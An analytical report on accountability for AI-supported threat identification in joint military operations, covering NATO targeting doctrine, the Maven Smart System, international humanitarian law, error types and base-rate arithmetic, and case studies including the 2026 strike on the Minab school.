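# Accountability for AI-supported threat identification in joint military operations

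## How a joint force decides that something is a threat

Threat identification is the judgement that a person, an object or a place is hostile or serves the enemy's military effort. Armed forces constantly make such judgements in war to decide what to attack and what to leave alone. In a joint operation, meaning here one carried out by two or more states, one person, or even one country, seldom makes the judgement alone. One state's satellite may supply the image, another state's analysts may write the description, a multinational headquarters may approve the target, and a pilot from a third state may drop the bomb.

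Computers have helped with this work for decades. Newer programs rely on machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An AI decision-support system uses such methods to gather data and to offer identifications, rankings or recommendations to the people who decide on the use of force. Both the people and the software can make mistakes. Who must explain a mistake, and to whom, depends on how the decision was made, so this report explains the procedure first.

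### The targeting cycle

Armed forces call the selection and engagement of targets "targeting", and the sequence of steps the "targeting cycle". NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), a public document that member states approved as guidance for their commanders and staffs, describes a six-phase cycle in detail.

Phase 1 sets the aims. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves broad "target sets" such as air defence forces, the petroleum industry or military leadership. NATO's top operational commander, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, passes the political guidance to the commander of the joint task force, who runs the operation and turns the guidance into objectives. A targeting annex to the operation plan specifies who may approve an attack, what counts as a positive identification and how staff must estimate civilian harm.

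In phase 2, target development, a particular person or thing becomes a target. Intelligence staff start from a shared database of entities in the area, which derives mainly from an American database and includes contributions from member states. They establish each candidate's identity, location, function, significance and description, and store the results in an electronic target folder. Other intelligence staff, at least one command level above the task force, coordinate a check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A Target Validation Board, chaired by the task force commander or a delegate and supported by operations, intelligence and legal staff, then decides whether the target fits the objectives and the law and whether the sources behind it are accurate and credible. Validated targets go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if special conditions apply. Places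 protected by law or NATO policy go on a separate no-strike list.

In phase 3, staff match weapons to targets and produce the collateral damage estimate, which is the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects. NATO has no method of its own for this estimate and uses the American one, and the states that own the weapons keep some of the data needed for it. In phase 4, the task force commander approves a prioritised list, which serves as a formal order to the air, land, maritime and other component commands. Those commands plan and carry out the missions in phase 5. A participating state can still keep its own forces out of an attack through a national officer whom soldiers often call the red card holder. In phase 6, intelligence staff assess what the attack hit and with what effect, a civilian casualty tracking mechanism should feed into the result, and the staff recommend whether to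 strike again.

By the time a crew receives a planned target, the identification is complete, with a supporting folder and several approvals. Under the doctrine, the crew must still rely on "the facts available to them and those that they should reasonably have obtained". NATO also requires staffs to keep formal records of decisions and of the advice they received, especially in phases 2 and 4. Anyone who later wants to know why a building was on the target list will depend on those records.

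The allies do not fully agree on what counts as a target. The United States attached ten reservations to the 2021 text. In one, it noted that it defines a target more narrowly than NATO does, as something that performs a function for the threat, and reserved the right to follow its own doctrine when it takes part in NATO targeting. A US officer and an allied officer may therefore apply different tests to the same entry.

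### Threats that appear suddenly

The six phases suit targets that staff know about in advance, an approach NATO calls deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting covers threats and opportunities that come up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. For these, staff follow a shorter sequence of finding the target, fixing its position, tracking it, choosing a weapon, engaging it and assessing the result. If the target has no existing file, staff must develop and validate the target on the spot.

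NATO prepares a table in advance that lists who may approve attacks on the most urgent targets. In the doctrine's example, the commander of a single component may approve an attack on a dangerous surface-to-air missile battery. An attack on a loaded ballistic missile launcher needs the task force commander's approval, and an attack on the enemy's national leadership needs the Supreme Allied Commander's. The commander may accept more risk, including a higher risk of collateral damage, to strike an urgent target quickly, provided the attack is lawful.

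An unknown aircraft closing on a ship or a missile battery leaves the crew only minutes to identify it. They can send an electronic query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, and compare the aircraft's behaviour and radar signature with known types. NATO counts such techniques among the means of positive identification, which it defines as reasonable certainty that something with a known function and location is a valid military objective. NATO doctrine uses the category "combat engagement" for situations too immediate for deliberate or dynamic targeting, and its procedures do not cover the right of self-defence. The validation board and the target folder have no role in these minutes. The rules of engagement, the identification criteria, the crew's training and the design of the equipment provide most of the protection for any passengers, and they have to be in place before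 the aircraft appears on the screen.

### What the software does, and how it differs from an autonomous weapon

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares the two technologies. Blanchard and Bruun write that decision-support software can describe a situation, predict what will happen, or recommend an action, and that one product may do all three. They use a condensed targeting cycle of four phases. Their examples and the other common functions fit into NATO's six phases roughly as follows.

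| Phase | What AI software can contribute | How far along |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aims and guidance | War games and forecasts that may influence the commander's goals | More aspiration than practice |
| 2. Target development | Detection of objects in imagery; fusion of sources; comparison of a person's habits with those of suspects; lists of candidates | Reportedly in use |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Suggestions of munitions; maps of critical infrastructure for collateral damage estimates | A US start-up has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions |
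| 4. Commander's decision | Ranking of targets; draft text and options for briefings | Ranking reportedly in use |
| 5. Execution | Tracking of targets; comparison of available weapons | Israel's "Where's Daddy?" reportedly alerts operators when a chosen person's phone reaches a given place |
| 6. Assessment | Input to damage assessments and after-action reports | Current or near-term |

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role under the Geneva Conventions, commissioned the report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. Its observations on the report explain how a machine-learning system recognises an object. Older rule-based software always gives the same output for the same input, and a user can follow the rule. A machine-learning system classes an object as a missile according to how closely it matches the things labelled "missile"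 in the training data, and its output is a probability. The ICRC gives the example of a program that classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, then predicts with 85 per cent confidence that it is an enemy tank, and then recommends long-range artillery. An analyst can check the initial classification against the picture, but the later output includes a judgement about allegiance and a plan of attack, and the percentage does not show which part of it is weak.

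Complex systems can also merge steps that different people used to perform. An image analyst, a signals analyst and a targeting officer would each have left notes that a colleague could dispute. When one program combines their work, the user may receive only a single recommendation to accept or reject. Ranking has a less obvious effect. Officers with limited time look at the top of a list, so items the software ranks at the bottom may get no attention.

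Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. It operates only in the execution phase and need not contain AI; some writers include landmines in this class. Blanchard and Bruun illustrate the practical difference with the false positive, a harmless person or object that the system wrongly identifies as a threat. In an autonomous weapon, a false positive leads directly to an attack unless something prevents it, whereas in a decision-support system it causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Militaries regard decision support as the safer use because of this human step, so its safety depends heavily on whether the person is really able to reject the output.

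The same system can be either decision support or an autonomous weapon, depending on its mode. In manual mode, the operator of the American Patriot air defence system decides whether to fire at a target that the system has detected and selected. In automatic mode, the system fires without the operator. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, a commentary in War on the Rocks, treats automated air defence as the closest precedent for AI in targeting, but points out that it works within narrow parameters that people set in advance. Software that nominates targets across a whole theatre of war has no such limits unless someone builds them in.

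### The Maven Smart System

The best-known product of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon programme that applied machine learning to surveillance video. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* dates the Smart System to 2021 and describes it as a single searchable database covering many previously separate sources, both classified and public. An officer can use it to look up a friendly unit's supply status, targeting data on an opponent or social-media reports of unrest. Later versions added large language models, which are AI models that produce text. In 2024 the Pentagon issued contracts worth more than $500 million to increase the number of American users from hundreds to thousands.

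According to War on the Rocks, Maven ran Anthropic's Claude model and helped to generate and prioritise targets during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. The war, in which a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab, made AI targeting a political issue. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) covered a September hearing in Washington on whether human checks can keep pace with it.

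NATO finalised its own purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out the formal requirement. On 22 June 2026 the alliance's version reached what NATO (2026) calls full technical operational capability, and the alliance's security board separately accredited it for the classified network. Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs the programme, said that NATO may now use it "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities". The milestone means that the software met the requirements of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's operations. It does not measure how often the system's identifications are right, and NATO's announcement gives no figure for this.

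The NATO version uses computer vision to mark possible targets and troop movements on operators' screens, according to a report in The Times of London relayed by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал in *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*. It also proposes courses of action, with the nearest available forces, the time to strike and the fuel required. By the same account, twenty operators can now do analytical work that once took about two thousand people, though the outlet gives no basis for the comparison. If the figure is roughly right, far fewer people now look at the material.

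NATO has published little about human authority over these decisions. Its most direct statement concerns a separate project, Next Generation Targeting, which is still in trials. NATO says on the project's page that the system can reduce 10,000 potential targets to a prioritised list of 1,000, cut the time from information to decision by more than half, and allow smaller staffs to validate more targets, while "human judgment remains the ultimate authority". The page does not specify what a person must check for each of the 1,000 targets, how long the check should take, or whether anyone looks at the 9,000 left off the list.

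Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who heads AI for NATO's Maven team, was blunter in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. Discussing how machines should exchange data in land warfare, Lubecke said that "the human can only get involved when they have to", while keeping enough agency to change the course of a fight. The two statements are compatible only if someone has written down when a human must get involved. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, from the London defence institute RUSI, similarly argues that European forces should target faster while keeping robust legal and ethical safeguards.

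The alliance has been more specific about national control of data. In *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, Rozouvan quotes David's assurance that the system runs on NATO data and NATO servers in NATO data centres. David also told SIGNAL Media that the alliance controls the updates. A state that supplies intelligence can limit how others use it, and the software can enforce the limit. Lubecke gives the example of an image that a state has marked "not for targeting". A tag in the image's metadata keeps it out of the targeting workflow, so nobody can use it there by mistake.

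That is a real improvement on trusting staff to remember a caveat, but it only controls what data goes in. A state might also want to know which identifications later relied on its data, for example after finding an error in the data, and the officers did not describe a function for that. Separately, France and Germany have voiced concern about depending on an American supplier, while Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands supported the system, according to 24 Канал.

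### The rules of international humanitarian law

International humanitarian law governs how parties fight an armed conflict, whatever tools they use. Its main rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States signed but never ratified. Many of these rules also bind states as customary international law.

Under the basic rule of distinction, forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but NATO members interpret direct participation differently. Under the treaty, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances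 at the time. Because the test depends on current circumstances, labels in a database can become outdated. A building that housed a command post in March may be a block of flats in May, but its label stays the same until someone updates it.

If the staff are unsure, the protocol requires them to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not serving the military. NATO doctrine includes the presumption for objects. The United States entered a reservation against it in 2021, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that one might demand more certainty than combat allows. The Pentagon moved closer to its allies' position in July 2023, when it revised its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective. Neither version sets a confidence score at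 which doubt ends, and nobody has agreed on one, so a person who sees a score of 85 per cent must still judge whether doubt remains.

Those who plan or decide on an attack must also take feasible precautions, meaning whatever is practically possible given the circumstances and the information reasonably available. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that avoid or at least reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military. Even an attack on a military objective must be proportionate, meaning that the civilian harm the attacker expects must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. A collateral damage estimate helps the commander judge this, but under NATO doctrine it may not replace the commander's judgement. The ICRC applies the same principle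 to AI and considers a commander unlikely to have met the legal duty if they rely solely on one system's output to decide that something is a military objective.

Under all of these rules, an attacker is judged on what they knew or should have known at the time. The Defensiestaf's *Onderzoeksrapport 'Mosul'* (2026), an internal inquiry by the Dutch defence staff, provides an example, though one with no reported use of AI. On 22 March 2016, Dutch F-16s bombed a building on the university grounds in Mosul, Iraq, that the coalition had marked as a headquarters of the armed group ISIS. The inquiry concluded that the attack very probably killed seven people, whom it presumes to have been civilians. It found that the building was a legitimate military target on the information available in 2016, but not on the information available now. An attack can therefore be lawful even if the identification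 behind it was wrong, and a family that asks why its relatives died may learn that nobody broke a rule.

### Accountability, responsibility, liability and contestation

Scholars of public administration commonly define accountability as having three parts: someone has a duty to explain their actions, a forum can question and judge the explanation, and consequences can follow. The forum might be a superior, a court, a parliament or an allied government, and the consequence might be a punishment, a payment, a new procedure or a public finding of fault. An internal review that nobody outside the unit can question lacks a forum, while a parliamentary debate in which the minister may decline to answer lacks the duty to explain.

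Responsibility concerns whose task or decision something was. A commander who approves a target list is responsible for it from that moment, even if no one ever asks about it. Liability is narrower, because it exists only where a legal rule penalises the conduct or requires compensation for it. A government can explain a strike to its parliament and pay the victims while denying all liability. The ICRC holds that responsibility for legal judgements stays with individuals and their commanders and cannot pass to a computer program. It adds that how these systems work and how people use them may make it harder to hold anyone to account, especially under criminal law.

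Contestation is a challenge to an identification, before or after an attack, that the challenger addresses to someone who can change it or answer for it. For a challenge to be workable, four conditions have to hold:

- the challenger knows that the identification exists;
- the challenger can see the grounds for it;
- the challenger has standing, that is, a recognised right to object;
- the objection reaches someone with the power to change the identification.

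A person must meet all of these conditions, and different people fail different ones. An analyst inside the headquarters can see the entry on the screen but has little basis for challenging a ranking whose sources are not shown. The ICRC addresses this situation by asking for systems that let users understand and challenge the outputs, compare them with another source of information and have time to deliberate. An allied officer normally has standing to challenge an entry, and NATO wants national representatives to see the target lists at their level. However, the officer may not be able to see the grounds for an entry if they rest on intelligence that a third state will not share.

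People affected by a threat identification cannot dispute it if they do not know about it. NATO routinely classifies its target material as secret and gives access only to those who need it for their work, so the people affected may not know that a target list exists. After an attack, survivors know that someone identified their house as a threat, but they may not know which state did so, on what evidence, or whom to contact.

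## What a wrong identification is, and where the error enters

An identification is wrong when it does not match the facts. A false positive treats something harmless as a threat and can lead to an attack on civilians. A false negative is a failure to recognise a real threat in time. On 1 March 2026, at the start of the war between the United States and Iran, an Iranian drone reached an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait undetected and killed six soldiers, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Armed forces fear both mistakes. A crew that fires at anything doubtful will miss fewer drones but hit more friendly forces and civilians. Waiting for certainty has the opposite effect.

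### Five kinds of error

"Faulty intelligence", a common explanation for a bad strike, can mean at least five different things. Each has its own cause, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

| Error | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | The model, or an analyst doing the same job, misclassifies what the sensor shows | Software labels a water tanker as a missile launcher |
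| Stale data | The label was right once, but the place or person has changed | A barracks has become a clinic, and the record still says "barracks" |
| Wrong boundary or identity | Staff draw an outline around too much, or attach facts to the wrong building or person | The outline of a base takes in the houses next door |
| Lost fact | Someone in the organisation knows the truth, but it never reaches the system or person that decides | An analyst's correction sits in a program that targeting staff do not use |
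| Misreading | The output is correct, but a person takes it to mean more than it does, or disregards it | Software marks "vehicle" and an officer reads "enemy vehicle" |

Accuracy tests usually measure only mislabelling. Testers run the software on images whose contents they already know and count the right answers. The software could label every image correctly and still contribute to a wrong identification, because the record it draws on is ten years old or because the officer misunderstands the result.

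Stale data is hard to notice because an old entry looks just like a new one unless it shows when someone last checked it. Boundary errors are a particular danger with walled compounds, because one database entry may cover dozens of buildings, and a label such as "naval base" then applies to all of them, including any family flats. When a fact is lost, an inquiry will find that the organisation had the right answer, but the people who approved the attack can truthfully say that they never saw it.

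A strike in Syria in 2019 may be an example of misreading. It took place during the American raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, Shabibi (2026) draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* to report that Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Barakat, a farm labourer in the vehicle, lost his right arm, and his two friends died. He said they were on their way home from work. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

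If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and a person then made the error of judging it a threat. Without the software's detection, though, nobody would have been looking at the car.

### Mistaken attacks and unlawful attacks

None of the five errors by itself breaks the law. The legal question is whether the people who planned and approved the attack had good reason for their belief and did everything feasible to check it. The same question applies to the Dutch bombing in Mosul, which involved no reported AI.

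A correct identification does not make an attack lawful either. The attack must still be proportionate, and a commander who bombs a house on a hunch breaks the duty to verify, even if enemy fighters turn out to be inside.

The kind of error affects the legal answer. An officer who relies on a record with no date and no warning may have little reason to doubt it. If another part of the same ministry has a correction, lawyers can argue about whether it was reasonably available to that officer. An officer who went ahead despite seeing a warning that the data were old will find it much harder to plead an honest mistake.

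The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of the intent, knowledge or recklessness that a war crime requires. It argues that the failure at Minab was so apparent that the planners could hardly deny having accepted the risk. A UN fact-finding mission has also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The strength of the Asser argument depends on what the planners believed and what they had seen, and the press accounts conflict on that point.

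### Why most of a system's flags can be wrong

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software examines 10,000 objects, 100 of which are threats. If it flags 90 per cent of the threats and 5 per cent of the harmless objects, it will flag 90 threats and 495 harmless objects.

| | Threats | Harmless objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
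| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flags, 495 are on harmless objects, so only about 15 per cent are right. Harmless objects outnumber threats by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among threats.

Statisticians call the share of threats in the whole population the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of threats that the system catches and *w* the share of harmless objects that it wrongly flags, then

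share of flags that are right = (*b* × *c*) / (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *w*).

Here that gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 0.154.

The same system is right about 9,495 of the 10,000 objects, so its supplier could truthfully claim 95 per cent accuracy. A program that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate but would find no threats. An officer can therefore learn very little about a particular flag from an accuracy figure without also knowing how common threats are in the area. If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were threats, as might happen close to a front line, the same software would produce 900 correct flags and 450 wrong ones, so two flags in three would be right. Officers who learned to trust the software at the front would trust it far too much in a city, where threats are rarer.

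Operators can usually choose the score above which the software flags an object. Suppose they lower it after a missed attack, so that the system catches 99 of the 100 threats but wrongly flags 15 per cent of the other objects. It would produce 1,584 flags, of which about 6 per cent would be right. Catching nine more threats would add 990 false alarms.

If a reviewer with new information rejected nine in ten of the 495 false flags and kept all the correct ones, the share of remaining flags that are correct would rise to nearly two-thirds. But a reviewer who only looks again at the same picture or record may repeat the same mistake.

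This arithmetic matters most when software sorts through large numbers of mostly harmless things, such as every vehicle in a drone's field of view. It matters less for a list of fixed sites that analysts have built up over years, like the one that included the school in Minab, because most entries on such a list probably are military.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the southern province of Hormozgan. The Associated Press called it the deadliest reported strike of the war (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Pentagon has withheld its investigation, and most details come from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

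The school building had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show a single site, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Images from 2016 show a fence between the two parts and a separate entrance for the school. A playground and sports markings had also appeared years before the attack, according to The New Indian Express's account of a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's findings. The school had its own website and was active on social media. It was still less than 100 yards from the naval installation, Military Times reports.

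American records continued to list the building as a military facility. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, says that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. Nobody had linked that tool to the official database the military uses to develop its targets, so the note never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The central database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input.

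The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, some three years after the fence went up, so its age alone cannot explain the mistake. Either nobody compared it with earlier imagery, or the people who looked at it accepted the label already in the file.

The war plan left little time to find the problem. Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the operation, and staff then had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express. Hindustan Times, relaying the same Bloomberg report, adds that the Trump administration had ordered an overwhelming opening assault. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If a single team had worked day and night for five days, a hypothetical figure, it would have had about seven minutes for each target.

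Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, legal advisers and commanders all reviewed the site, and their confidence that it was military stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express. Their agreement was weak evidence because they seem to have relied on the same wrong entry. US Central Command, the command responsible, had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no member of the team looked at the site. American doctrine also offers an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that no commander could conceivably skip this check for the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder's summary does not make clear whether Central Command carried it out.

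CNN's reporting is more damaging to the commanders. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen writes that critical databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of Cohen's sources gave "expediency" as the reason. This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account, in which reviewers were confident at every stage. Both accounts could be true if the warnings covered so many entries that staff stopped reading them, or if only senior officers decided what to do about them. The public accounts do not show which explanation is correct, and a court or inquiry would need to know.

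According to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), the bombing across Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time, and the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later. Parents were already hurrying there to take their children home. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, and that three missiles struck the compound in rapid succession. Officials cited by Bloomberg said two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school itself.

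Reported death tolls range from more than 150 to 182. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people died, a figure cited by Human Rights Watch (2026), which matched some of the names on victim lists with details on body bags and caskets. Iranian state media, as quoted by Cohen, reported 182 deaths, of whom 168 were children and 14 were adults. Military Times reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, citing UN and Iranian officials. Just Security reports at least 165. The UN fact-finding mission put the toll at more than 150, according to Hindustan Times, and a letter of 24 July from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) also gives a figure of over 150 civilians. Counts of children alone differ too. Bloomberg counted 123 and the Los Angeles Times estimated 120, which are 45 and 48 fewer than Iranian state media reported.

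### "Humans, not AI" and "over-reliance on AI"

Two explanations of the strike seem to contradict each other, mostly because they refer to different errors. In March 2026, the news site Semafor reported that former officers and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had identified heavy dependence on AI as one of the causes.

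Albergotti's sources were referring to outdated and missing data. Analysts did not recognise the changes in satellite images, and they either missed public information about the school or failed to put it in the targeting database. The compound was probably on a list that Central Command had maintained for decades, so the military would not have needed a computer-vision model to find it. At the time, according to Albergotti, the military used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets. The Los Angeles Times later gave details of the missing information in its account of the 2019 note. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined so much as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism that it was hard in 2017 to find people for the jobs.

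Bloomberg's sources described a misreading. Some Central Command personnel expected the Maven Smart System to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, Hindustan Times reports. Maven apparently showed them what the database contained, and they took the absence of a warning to mean the entry was sound, although the system could not reliably check this. The commanders in CNN's account misread the evidence in a different way, by setting aside correct warnings.

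Early reports also suggested a wrong boundary or identity. The New York Times (2026) reported preliminary findings that officers had used outdated data to create target coordinates for strikes on a base that had once included the school. That would be a boundary error caused by stale data. In a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one source said that officials had identified the building as a factory. A second source mentioned an arms depot in the same area but did not know whether officials had mistaken the school for it. The later reports describe a Revolutionary Guard facility and do not repeat either version.

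Mislabelling by a model is the least supported explanation for the error, although many people suspected it first. The accounts by Semafor, CNN, Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times do not describe a program that classed a picture of the school as a base.

Published accounts differ widely on what the AI contributed. Defense One (2026) objects to descriptions of Anthropic's Claude as the system behind Central Command's core decisions and stresses that it was one part of Maven. Albergotti describes a tool that scans and summarises documents. Military Times writes that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications, and The Decoder writes that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A program that ranks targets can move a wrongly labelled building up the list even if it played no part in the labelling. To find out whether that happened in Minab, investigators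 would need the system's logs.

Some critics see speed as AI's real contribution. An article on Palestina Komitee's site argues that people failed to update a database and that other people built a system fast enough to make the failure lethal. That is fair, but the software did not set the timetable. The administration wanted an overwhelming first strike. Without Maven, the staff might have approved fewer targets or given each one even less attention, and the published evidence does not show which.

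Palantir maintains that the military, not the company, has to answer for the data and find any faults in the intelligence, and that nothing points to a failure of its software. If that describes the product accurately, officers were relying on a check that did not exist, and someone should have told them. After the attack came to light, the company built tools to look for such inconsistencies, according to a Bloomberg source. The check was therefore probably technically possible earlier, though this does not mean Palantir had a duty to provide it. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, answered questions about it by pointing to the thorough work of its analysts. The agency, Palantir and the command can each say that the missing check was someone else's job.

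### The American aircraft shot down over Kuwait

In March 2026, during the same war, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighter jets. Reports blame a human pilot, so the case is not evidence of an AI failure. The conditions were nearly the opposite of those in Minab, where the building had stood in the same place for years and several groups of specialists examined its file. Forces have minutes at most to identify an aircraft in flight, which leaves no time for such a review.

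The basic mistake was that a person mislabelled friendly aircraft as hostile, with no model involved. Such a mistake may result from lost information, for example if one ally knows where its aircraft are but the information does not reach the other ally's cockpit. The remedy would then be a better link between the two forces, not better eyesight or a better classifier.

The pressure to avoid a false negative was also intense. CBS News reports that American investigators described the Iranian attacks on US bases in the war's opening hours as the heaviest sustained aerial assault on US forces since the Second World War. The drone that got through at Port Shuaiba showed the harm a missed threat could do. It is not known whether this pressure influenced the pilot, but people tend to fire sooner in such situations. The loss of the three jets is a reason not to treat unaided human identification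 as a safe baseline and every machine error as a new risk.

### Whether AI support makes errors rarer

Human analysts outperform Maven in the best-known accuracy figures. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The first generation of Maven's models had an accuracy below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10 per cent, according to Manson's book as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

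A confidence score can mislead users. In a separate test in 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, although its confidence score was 90 per cent, Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One, according to Military Times. Simpson blamed training data that did not suit the task.

These numbers date from 2024 or earlier, and image recognition has improved quickly since, so they are a poor guide to the software that Central Command used in 2026. They also measure only one of the five errors, mislabelling. Comparing the accuracy of software and analysts ignores that the two can work together. Analysts cannot watch every hour of drone video, and a program with 60 per cent accuracy may still help if it points them to footage they would never have opened. Whether analysts make fewer mistakes with the program depends on whether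 they check its suggestions or simply accept them.

Results in the field would be better evidence than laboratory scores. The most direct attempt to find them is the study of Somalia that Airwars and The Intercept published on 18 November 2026. The United States introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in the country since 2007, and the study compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures:

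| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase corresponds to the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 before Maven to about 0.52 afterwards. At the earlier rate, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 people, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the additional strikes and 19 to the higher toll per strike. The change in the share of harmful strikes is also based on small numbers, about 9 harmful strikes in the first period and a little over 30 in the second, and a difference of that size could arise by chance.

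The study's larger problem is that much else changed at the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened rules that had required commanders to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised civilian deaths even without Maven. The study has no comparison group, such as a similar campaign in which the rules changed but Maven was absent.

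It is also impossible to tell which strikes used AI. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a US military spokesperson says that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. The headline of Shabibi's Intercept article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), may lead readers to infer that AI caused the rise. The article itself says only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the data support that. Palantir calls its technology critical to protecting civilians. The Somalia figures do not support that claim, but they do not show that Maven caused the additional deaths either.

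Even if AI makes each identification more reliable, it could lead to more wrong strikes by increasing the total number of strikes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software cuts the share of wrong strikes from 2 per cent to 1 per cent and helps a force carry out 1,000 strikes instead of 100. Wrong strikes would rise from 2 to 10. Albergotti, who expects automation to prove safer overall, concedes that it could make deadly errors on a large scale.

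But Albergotti also argues that AI could have prevented the Minab strike. An internet search or a scan of Iranian business listings would have turned up the school, and software that compares old and new satellite images could have picked out the wall and the new entrance. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

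The argument is good if the AI checks independent sources. A program that reads only the targeting database will repeat whatever the database contains, as apparently happened with Maven. Albergotti's statement that AI would be unlikely to make this error is therefore too general.

A low base rate is also much less of a problem for a tool that searches for mistakes than for one that searches for threats. Suppose a checking program with the same invented error rates as before reviews 1,000 approved targets, 10 of which are wrong. It would catch 9 of the 10 mistakes and question about 50 sound targets, so only about 15 per cent of its warnings would be right, as in the earlier example. But its false alarms only take up some of an analyst's time or delay an attack, while a false alarm from a threat detector can get someone killed if nobody catches it. A force can therefore use a rather inaccurate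 program to check its targets.

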